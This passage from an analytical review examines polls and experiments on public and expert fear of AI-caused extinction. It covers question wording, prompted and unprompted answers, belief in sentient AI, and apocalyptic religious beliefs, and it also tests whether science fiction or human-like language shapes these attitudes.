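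The headline figure depends on which answers journalists add together. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted everyone who told POLITICO's pollster that the risk was at least moderate. Leaving out the "moderate" group would have given 37 per cent, and counting only the people who thought destruction almost certain would have given 17 per cent. Adding the 15 per cent who saw a very small risk would have given 78 per cent. The 63 per cent figure is defensible as a measure of fear, since a moderate risk of everyone dying is a good reason to be afraid, but it is not the share of Americans who expect to be destroyed.

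Smaller changes in wording and order have had surprisingly little effect. In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, people read about technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity" just before they were asked about the end of the human race. Critics on social media thought the passage had frightened them. In its second poll, YouGov moved the passage later, listed AI among other dangers, and skipped the question about concern for the one in ten who called extinction by AI impossible. The share who said they were concerned was 46 per cent in both polls.

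YouGov also ran a small experiment on whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development. It randomly gave each respondent a bare question, one that cited the worried technology leaders, or one that also quoted their critics. Support was 57, 61 and 60 per cent respectively. Rethink Priorities used another wording and found 51 per cent support. Even careful pollsters can therefore shift a result by several points through wording, but a gap as large as that between 4 and 73 per cent comes from asking different questions.

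Some answers may not reflect settled beliefs. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", but 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24 per cent must have said both. The two answers can be consistent, since an undecided person may give each future a fair chance, and a machine might escape control without being cleverer than people. Still, these respondents seem to have read one statement at a time and found each plausible.

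How a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll introduced AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48 per cent did in a Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine a hostile machine with a will of its own. But the Rethink Priorities poll also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from, which left fewer people in the middle, so the phrase may explain only part of the difference.

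### Picking from a list and answering unprompted

All the polls in the first table name AI as a danger before asking about it. Rethink Priorities instead asked respondents to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 42 per cent, a pandemic 8 per cent and AI 4 per cent, which was less than an asteroid. The list still prompted respondents by including AI, and the question did not record second choices. Someone who thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI would be counted only under nuclear war, however much both frightened them.

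In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults, without prompting, to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Nine per cent of respondents mentioned AI or robots. Climate change was the most common answer, at 58 per cent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42 per cent and pandemics at 37 per cent. Asteroids and other cosmic events got 25 per cent. In an earlier survey with a similar open question, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, found that about 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch people named AI.

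In 2023 YouGov had let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17 per cent chose AI or robots, nearly double the share who named them in the open survey. Climate change was more common in the open survey, where 58 per cent named it, than on the list, where 38 per cent chose it. One reason is that most people filled in all three blanks in the open survey but ticked only about two boxes on the list. That should have made every danger more common in the open answers, but AI was still less common there.

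Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the gap between prompted and unprompted answers. AI may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, and then seem plausible. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down, and seeing AI on a list reassures them that it is a respectable answer. The first explanation would suggest that the high prompted figures reflect shallow concern, and the second that the unprompted figures are too low. The surveys also date from before OpenAI's agents were in the news, so more people might now think of AI unprompted.

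### Expecting extinction and voting on something else

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent of all voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI in their top two. This means that about 93 per cent of those who thought extinction likely (25 divided by 27) did not consider AI a top-two issue.

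In the same figures, 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their top two priorities. Only about a third of them, or about 2 per cent of all voters, also expected extinction. The rest presumably had other reasons, such as jobs. Rounding makes these small shares unreliable, but a candidate who campaigned only on human extinction would ignore most of the voters who care most about AI.

The title of Jain's video says that these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. Two places is very few, and a voter with a sick child and a rent increase may fill both without thinking about the end of the world. Others may see nothing a politician could do. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. He gives the example of abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but Republicans suffered for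 it only after the Supreme Court had done it. The comparison has a weakness, since voters can't punish anyone after an extinction. They could react to smaller disasters, though by October 2026 the attack on Hugging Face didn't seem to have been large enough.

It is also possible that many of the 27 per cent don't hold their belief in the way that leads householders to buy fire insurance. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72 per cent answered a little or not at all. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting extinction. People who really feared extinction might still worry more about losing their jobs, which they can picture and do something about.

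### The eight stories in "Scary Robots"

Most pollsters ask about one bad outcome. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had found four hopes and four fears in their survey of 300 works about intelligent machines, and *Scary Robots*, their 2019 paper with Coughlan, reports how the British public saw all eight. The 1,078 respondents were on an online panel that a research agency ran for the BBC. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read a one-sentence description of each hope and fear, in random order. They marked the ones they had come across, then scored all eight from 1 to 10, once for how exciting they were and once for how likely.

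| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Dominance | Strengthen the country's military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Obsolescence | Replace the need for people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
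| Immortality | Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Alienation | Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Gratification | Be the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

In the survey, only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The idea of AI as a perfect friend, which the researchers had meant as a hope, worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. This response seems consistent with Cave and Dihal's earlier argument that each hope in fiction contains a fear.

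The transhumanist story that AI might make people more machine than human was the least widely known in the survey, and the fewest people thought it likely. Only 19 per cent thought it likely that people would live forever, as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec promised their readers. The idea of computers becoming more powerful than people was much better known, and 30 per cent thought it likely, nearly twice as many as thought it unlikely. The survey included no story about God or the end of the world, so there are no results to compare for the religious-apocalyptic version.

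Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought four of the stories were likely to come true. Their figures don't support "most", since only 48 per cent rated even the story of easier daily life as likely. They counted a story as likely only if a person gave it 8, 9 or 10. For the uprising, 54 per cent of people were counted as finding it neither likely nor unlikely. If the poll had offered "somewhat likely" as an answer, many of them would have chosen it, and a headline could have included them among those who expect an uprising.

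The survey is best known for finding that a quarter of people took AI to mean robots. That quarter was 156 of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, or about one in seven of the whole sample. Another 42 per cent of the descriptions were reasonable, mentioning computers that learn or make decisions. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of them *The Terminator*. Although the question only asked what AI was, nearly 8 per cent of respondents expressed anxiety, and dozens wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

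Nearly 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or the government, and others thought no one could stop the technology. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" People who feel this way have little reason to rank AI among their political priorities, even if it terrifies them. Like Richard Sutton, they believe the outcome is not up to them, though their reasons are more ordinary than his.

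### The public and AI researchers

AI researchers seem no more frightened than the public, although they know more about the technology. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a chance of 5 per cent or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The American public's median answer in June 2023 was higher, at about 15 per cent, even though the question covered only extinction before 2100. Many people in both groups gave very low answers, though, and the public's most common answer, about 1 per cent, was lower than the researchers' median.

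Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take part in the survey. He declined after reading the questions, arguing that many of them came from the point of view of someone already worried about doom. For some, respondents had to assume that people would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline. He also doubted that many respondents had carefully analyzed the risk before giving a number.

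His complaint about the assumption is fair when a journalist quotes an answer without its condition. But researchers can sensibly ask what would happen if such a machine existed, as engineers ask what would happen if a dam broke. His complaint about the lack of analysis is harder to answer. AI Impacts asked separate groups of researchers slightly different questions. The median answer was 5 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, and 10 per cent for one caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second kind of catastrophe is only a part of the first, so it can't be more probable. The researchers made the same mistake as the public in YouGov's poll, rating the danger higher when the question named a cause.

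Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions left out how AI was supposed to kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation and suspected that the people who answered were more junior and keener to be heard. About one in seven of those invited answered. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that campaigns on AI risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that her colleagues' beliefs varied widely and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments herself. She thought it was important to know whether most researchers were concerned, and that at least one survey should include the question.

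A smaller study helps to explain why experts disagree. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, an idea central to much of the technical argument. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they read the arguments, but it is just as possible that people who already worry seek them out. Either way, an AI researcher's estimate of the risk often does not reflect a judgement of the technical argument, because the researcher may never have come across it.

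### Asking about succession

None of these polls included a question about whether AI systems will take humanity's place in deciding the future. Questions about extinction come close, but some people who fear extinction don't expect succession, and others expect succession without extinction. For example, someone who thinks terrorists will use AI to design a plague can say that AI will probably destroy humanity without expecting machines to rule afterwards. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous agents. So many of the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival may have feared what other people would do with AI.

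AI could also succeed humanity while leaving everyone alive. In the October poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 62 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. That loss is closer to gradual disempowerment than extinction is, although respondents may have been thinking of students who can't write an essay by themselves. The Russian question and the Yahoo/YouGov statement about machines that humans can't control are closer to the technical version, and around six in ten people accepted each. The British survey's sentence about computers becoming more powerful than us describes something like succession, but leaves out its cause and what the computers would do with their power.

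A pollster could ask whether humans, machines or a mixture of the two will make the most important decisions a century from now, and then ask those who answer "machines" whether that would be good or bad. Answers to the second question would test Vox's guess that the average person finds succession repugnant, and would separate people who fear machine successors from any who, like Moravec, look forward to them.

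## Surveys on machine minds, religion and the end of the world

Polls show how many people fear AI, but not what else those people believe. Someone who expects machines to become conscious, someone waiting for the Antichrist and someone who simply distrusts technology companies could all tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity. Researchers have measured belief in machine consciousness, support for mind uploading and expectations about the end of the world, mostly among Americans. Few also asked the same people how much they feared AI, so there is little evidence connecting these beliefs with that fear.

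### Belief in machines that feel

The Sentience Institute, a think tank interested in the moral status of animals and machines, has surveyed Americans about AI since 2021. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is mainly about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis et al., 2024) reports one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 people in all. Respondents saw more mind in AI and cared more about its welfare than the researchers had predicted in writing before the first wave, and both measures had risen by 2023.

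People can see some mind in a machine without believing that it feels. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a report on one of the 2023 waves, found that about the same share of people thought current AI was sentient as in 2021, although ChatGPT had appeared in between. In the newest figures, from late 2024, 17 per cent of 1,099 adults said sentient AI already existed, 45 per cent said it didn't and 38 per cent weren't sure. Asked whether sentient AI was possible at all, 35 per cent said yes, 25 per cent said no and 40 per cent weren't sure.

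In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) compare those answers with those of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Only 11 per cent of the Prolific group thought sentient AI existed. The group also saw less risk in AI, and differences in age, politics and experience with AI didn't account for the gap. Many psychologists recruit through Prolific, so their samples may understate both belief in sentient AI and fear of AI.

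A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how sure people are. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked for probabilities instead in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at major conferences. They defined subjective experience to include any form of consciousness, whether pleasant, painful or neutral. The table gives the median answers.

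| What people estimated | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some AI system had experiences in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that no AI system ever will | 25% | 10% |

Researchers were slightly more sceptical than the public about the AI systems of the time and more confident about those at the end of the century. Opinions differed far more within each group than the medians differed between the groups.

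Americans in the AIMS surveys typically expected sentient AI within about five years. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which conscious AI would be as likely as not to exist, and the median in both groups was 2050. Both methods made the dates earlier, because the AIMS researchers left people who answered "never" out of their 2023 figures and Dreksler and colleagues didn't allow that answer to this question. The gap of two decades between two careful surveys suggests that many people had no forecast until they were asked.

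The public and the researchers disagreed more clearly about what a machine could do without feeling anything. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability on the list that a majority of researchers thought required it. Someone who shares the public's view might decide that software without feelings will never take over a court, and so overlook gradual disempowerment. Another person with the same view might see software doing a judge's work well and conclude that it must be conscious.

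### Seeing a mind and fearing it

In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. Each person rated seven statements chosen at random from fourteen, so only about 400 members of the public judged this one, but the gap between agreement and disagreement among them is too wide to be due to sampling error.

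Most Americans therefore seem to associate machine consciousness with danger, as the writers of *The Terminator* did. Some may imagine a machine that resents its owners, and others a machine that wins sympathy, then rights, then property. Neither the public nor the researchers reached a consensus on whether conscious systems would treat people more morally. The answer also doesn't mean that people consider unconscious AI safe, since a person can accept the whole technical argument and still think that feelings would make things worse.

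For existing chatbots, the relation is reversed. In the 2023 survey of 1,099 adults, people who saw more mind in large language models, the software behind chatbots, tended to score lower on two measures of fear about AI. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked how far the models had each of 14 mental capacities and averaged the answers. One fear measure averaged answers about existential risk, including agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The other averaged answers about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

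The list of capacities probably explains much of this result. It included being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping to goals that are safe for humans, and anyone who credits a chatbot with all of these has little reason to fear it. The researchers found three clusters of answers that tended to go together. Nine capacities, including friendliness, safe goals and rational thinking, belonged mainly to the first. The second consisted mostly of seeking power, having one's own motives and choosing one's own goals. The third consisted of having feelings and experiencing emotions.

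The reported correlation is for the average of all 14 items, in which friendliness and rationality heavily outweigh feelings. People who think chatbots seek power could be more frightened than everyone else, and the average would not show it. Correlating fear of extinction with only the two items about feelings would be a much more useful test of whether the fear depends on consciousness.

Even a clear correlation between seeing a mind in AI and liking or trusting it wouldn't show which came first. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may come to see a mind in it, while someone who already distrusts AI may refuse to see one. Results for science fiction are similarly mixed. In Pauketat and colleagues' 2023 survey, people who thought reality was coming to match science fiction saw slightly more risk in AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it, and these last two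 links were stronger. Keen fans of the genre were also warmer towards AI. So if films and novels spread the fear, they don't do it simply by attracting devoted fans.

People's views on policy depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In the main AIMS surveys, support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. Yet only 31 per cent of Dreksler and colleagues' public sample agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, and 41 per cent disagreed. Part of the gap arises because the AIMS researchers exclude people with no opinion when calculating percentages. But excluding everyone who took neither side from Dreksler and colleagues' results raises support only to 43 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from the wording, since more people agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems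 (41 per cent) than supported a government ban.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked both groups how people should treat an AI system that the respondents felt confident was conscious. Strong majorities wanted it to be accountable for its actions and behave honestly. Many also supported some protection for it, such as respect or the care people give to pets. The least popular ideas were autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting and citizenship, and rights to energy, maintenance and self-development. People who would deny a conscious machine the vote are unlikely to want it to inherit the world. These answers are the closest available evidence of what the public thinks of successionism, although nobody asked about the machines Daniel Faggella has in mind, which would be wiser or kinder than people.

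### Uploading, enhancement and the human boundary

The transhumanist hope also depends on people wanting to change what they are. In their 2023 survey, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis found general opposition to mind uploading and strong support for a ban on developing AI-enhanced humans. Such a ban would rule out the merger of humans and AI that Kurzweil promises.

Neither question is quite about succession. A woman might support uploading to save her dying husband, without wanting uploaded minds to govern anyone. People who want to ban enhancement may fear a class of superior humans, surgery or the companies that would sell the enhancements.

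Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison came closer to asking about the boundary in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,519 adults held from 7 to 16 October 2025. They asked what effects the use of AI in science and technology would have, and then whether creating AI was right.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
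| AI will allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% | 20.5% | 13.6% |
| AI will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| AI will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| AI will let us control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 39.7% | 28.1% | 32.0% |
| It would be irresponsible not to create AI, given the potential benefits | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
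| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| It is wrong to create AI, whatever the benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |

The first two statements could come from a transhumanist book, and about two thirds of Americans agreed with each. But the researchers had introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars, music recommendations and photo apps that recognise faces. Respondents who agreed that AI would blur the line between human and machine may have been thinking of fake videos or chatbot essays, and they could have taken "current limits" to mean either death or incurable disease.

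Surprisingly, fewer than three in ten Americans agreed that humanity has no right to the power of creation, an idea central to many religious objections. Expecting AI to cross forbidden boundaries didn't lead most people to reject it. At least 30 per cent of the sample must have expected this without agreeing that humanity should lack the power to create AI. Perhaps they think AI is acceptable in itself but expect somebody to misuse it, or perhaps they see no point in objecting to something that already exists.

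Eom and colleagues also found confusion about whether software can be a moral agent. Only 20.2 per cent thought generative AI, which produces text and images, could tell right from wrong, but 65.3 per cent thought it should bear responsibility for the consequences of its decisions. Some respondents may have meant that the company should pay. Others seem ready to blame a machine, as people might blame a dangerous dog, without believing that it understands what it did.

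### What churchgoers worry about

American Christians have many worries about AI, but pollsters have asked mostly about the Church. In September 2025, Lifeway Research put three questions to 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least monthly. Its report, *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, found that 61 per cent were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, including 67 per cent of those with evangelical beliefs and 55 per cent of the rest. Still, 44 per cent saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare a sermon.

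Lifeway's figures can't show that beliefs about prophecy explain the difference between 67 and 55 per cent, though evangelicals have written a lot about the mark of the beast. Lifeway counts people as evangelical if they strongly agree with four statements, about the authority of the Bible, the importance of spreading the faith, Christ's death and salvation through him alone. Neither these statements nor Lifeway's three questions are about the end times, and none of the questions is about machines taking humanity's place.

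Barna, a research company that studies religion, reports in *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* that 65 per cent of practising Christians and 79 per cent of Protestant pastors were concerned about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God. Among practising Christians, 72 per cent worried about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 73 per cent about people losing their faith because of it. The figures come from a survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and one of 442 pastors the following month.

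The worry about a substitute for God is close to the Vatican's warning against idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova*. A believer could have this worry and still be sure that humans will always control the machines, since people can worship an object they made and own. Barna didn't ask about succession, so its 65 per cent can't count as support for the religious-apocalyptic version.

Many of the worried Christians also trust AI. Almost half of practising Christians (48 per cent) said they would trust it at least somewhat with their spiritual growth, and 83 per cent worried that it would misinterpret scripture, so at least 31 per cent must have said both. Only 12 per cent of pastors would trust it with spiritual growth. People who ask a chatbot about a Bible passage have more chances to notice its mistakes, so trust and worry could easily grow together. People can have the concerns reported in these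 surveys and still use AI daily, and those concerns are much milder than the horror that Paul Kingsnorth or Joe Allen expresses.

### Americans who expect the end

Belief that the end is near is common in the United States. In a survey on religion and the climate, the Pew Research Center (2022) found that about four in ten American adults believed humanity was living in the end times. Verasight's *Just over half believe the final battle between good and evil is here* reports that in March 2026, 52 per cent of 1,000 adults agreed that this battle is here and that "we must stand with the full armor of God". Many Christians use that New Testament phrase about everyday temptation, so some people may have agreed with the call to faith and given little thought to the timing of the battle. Neither organisation mentioned AI in its question.

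To learn whether such beliefs affect how people see AI, researchers have to measure both in the same people. *End of world beliefs are common* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) did so, though AI was a small part of the work. The researchers first ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people to develop a questionnaire. For the main study, they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. They then surveyed 1,409 Americans, recruiting Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

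Earlier researchers mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet's 25-item questionnaire covers five dimensions: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the person has over it, and whether it will turn out good or bad. Human and divine causes are separate dimensions because a believer may think God will end the world by letting humans ruin it.

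After the questionnaire, each person read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from five: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the extreme actions included spending a tenth of the country's economic output on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

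Nearly a third of respondents expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the planet. A few of these endings lead to a utopia, as in 2 Baruch.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) and StudyFinds describe how each dimension related to people's view of the risk they had read about.

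| Belief about the end of the world | What tended to go with it |
|---|---|
| It is close | Seeing the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Seeing the risk as more severe |
| A divine or supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme action |
| I have some influence over it | More tolerance of the risk, and more support for extreme action |
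| It will be good in the end | More tolerance of the risk, and more support for extreme action |

The distinction between human and divine causes of the end of the world is the most useful result for understanding the fear of AI. People who think humans will bring about the end have a reason to take nuclear weapons or machines seriously and try to stop them, while those who leave it to God have less reason to spend a tenth of the economy on preventing it. However, UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports Billet's finding that religious and non-religious people alike gave humans an important role in the fate of the species. A believer who sees AI as both the work of human pride and part of God's plan would feel inclined both to try to prevent the end and to leave it to God.

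The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, because people who welcome the end might be expected to let it come rather than support extreme action. Billet's team found that neither religious fundamentalism nor a tendency to believe conspiracy theories explained the result. One possible explanation is that the "extreme actions" were themselves upheavals. Someone who looks forward to the fall of a corrupt order may not mind overthrowing a government, whatever the stated purpose.

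Evangelical Protestants and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause and to think the end would be good. People with no religion were the least likely to expect a divine cause and thought the end was further off, but they were about as likely as the others to think humans could cause a catastrophe. Secular fear of the end therefore seems to differ from religious fear over who is responsible and what comes afterwards. The Apocalyptic AI writers Geraci describes, who expect a glorious outcome without God, would be unusual among the non-religious people in this sample.

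StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in how severe people thought a risk was, and about 16 per cent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These figures are substantial for research on attitudes, but most of the variation had other sources. StudyFinds sets them beside a figure of less than 6 per cent for political conservatism, which is the share of variation in end-of-world beliefs that conservatism explains. The comparison makes politics look weak, but the 6 per cent figure doesn't measure how well politics predicts views of risk.

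All of this is only indirect evidence about AI. About a fifth of the sample, some 280 people, judged technological risks, an average of fewer than 50 from each religious group. The examples of technological risk included disinformation as well as AI. Nobody asked them whether machines would replace humanity. The figures of 15 and 16 per cent are for global threats in general and might be quite different for a machine that some believers regard as the image of the beast.

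The data are also correlational, because Billet's team assigned the type of risk at random but could not assign beliefs about God. Petrova notes that the links held after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and other traits, but an unmeasured trait could still explain both the belief and the reaction to risk. The influence could also run the other way, if people frightened by the news conclude that the end must be near.

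Studies of climate change give a further reason for caution. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study, describes the evidence linking beliefs about the end times to climate attitudes as mixed. It cites research on young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse more as a chance of renewal than as sheer destruction. PsyPost reports five studies in which Lifshin found that people who believed firmly in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios than people who did not. If that holds for AI, people who think this life is the only one would have the most to fear from extinction, and they are the same group that uploading is meant to console.

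### Outside America and the Abrahamic religions

Most of this evidence is about Americans, since the AIMS researchers, Dreksler and colleagues, the Wisconsin team, Lifeway and Barna all drew their public samples from the United States. Billet's team included Canadians in its pilot studies and found that they thought about the end of the world in ways similar to Americans, but UBC Psychology notes that the team didn't test whether those beliefs affected how Canadians saw global risks.

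Most of this research focuses on Christians, but Billet's main study also included Muslims. According to StudyFinds, they had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, and belief seemed to be stronger among older Muslims, whereas in most groups the young believed more. But these Muslims lived in the United States, where they are a small minority with its own history, so their answers can't be generalized to people in Indonesia or Egypt. The results also don't show how many Muslims connect AI with the Dajjal.

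Billet's questionnaire might also work badly in cultures where people think of time as a cycle. "The end of the world" means something different to a Hindu who expects the universe to dissolve and begin again, or to anyone who expects to be reborn in it. Petrova reports that the researchers want to study such traditions next. Such a survey could also test Geraci's contrast between Japan and the West. Researchers would need to ask people in both places whether an object can have a spirit, whether they expect a final judgment and whether they fear machine successors. They would then need to check whether the religious answers predict the fear within each country as well as between countries.

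## Experiments on what changes people's beliefs

Surveys show which beliefs go together, but not whether a film, an article or a warning caused the fear. Researchers have tested this, mostly on Americans, with film references, news headlines and long articles, usually asking for people's views within minutes.

### "Killer robots" and science fiction fans

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using Hollywood to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and describe the results on the website Good Authority. They showed people a list of hit films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got the list before the questions about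 autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half got it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference across the whole sample. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that using the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" in the question did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves, not the label.

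People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among the most devoted viewers, opposition was stronger still if they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder of the films probably did strengthen their opposition. But people had chosen for themselves how much science fiction to watch, so the films may not have caused the opposition they already felt.

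With about 500 people in each half, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). But Young and Carpenter's article gives no effect sizes, and being asked a question about *The Terminator* is a much weaker stimulus than watching the film. The experiment was also about weapons policy, and a person can oppose autonomous weapons without expecting them to escape military control, let alone replace humanity.

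The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoids, which was associated with a stronger mental link between such robots and themselves. The team argues that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. A film can therefore make robots more familiar, but the main finding concerns understanding, not fear of a takeover. One film also can't represent a genre that includes both *Astro Boy* and *The Terminator*.

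### Why viewing habits prove little

Most research on science fiction only compares people who watch a lot of it with people who don't. In February 2024, for example, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about their viewing and about two hypothetical technologies, mind uploading and making other planets habitable. Average support for developing mind uploading was 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 4. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with about 0.3 points more support, after the researchers controlled for age, gender, politics, religion and other traits. Each step in how closely people followed science and technology news was associated with about 0.4 points more.

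The importance people placed on religion did not predict their support for uploading. That is surprising if uploading is a rival to the religious promise of eternal life, as the comparison with apocalyptic religion suggests. But a person can consider religion important without believing in a resurrection, and the survey included no questions about specific doctrines.

Heavy viewers of science fiction seem more opposed than others to autonomous weapons but more favourable to mind uploading. Their support for mind uploading would be odd if films simply made people afraid of machines. Viewers may learn to distinguish between technologies, or the films may have little to do with either attitude.

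A correlation can't show whether watching science fiction changes people's beliefs, because people choose what they watch. Someone may watch *The Matrix* because they already like the idea of uploading, or because it confirms their distrust of computers. An unmeasured trait, such as curiosity, could also lead people both to the genre and to an interest in strange technologies. The survey also recorded how often people watched science fiction but not which films, so a *Star Trek* fan and a *Terminator* fan who watched equally often would get the same score.

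### Human-like words

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether journalists' habit of writing as if software had a mind changes what readers think. In the main experiment, 718 Americans recruited through Prolific each read seven or eight pages of real articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and purchases. The researchers edited the articles into two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, they wrote in one version that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands the mechanisms behind the models.

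Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as job losses, safety testing and loss of control. One statement was that people might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive.

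A few pages that describe software as a thinking being don't seem to make people much more afraid of losing control of it. Belief in machine consciousness could still affect this fear, because participants may have read "think" as a figure of speech, like saying a car doesn't want to start. Years of such language could also have an effect that half an hour of it doesn't.

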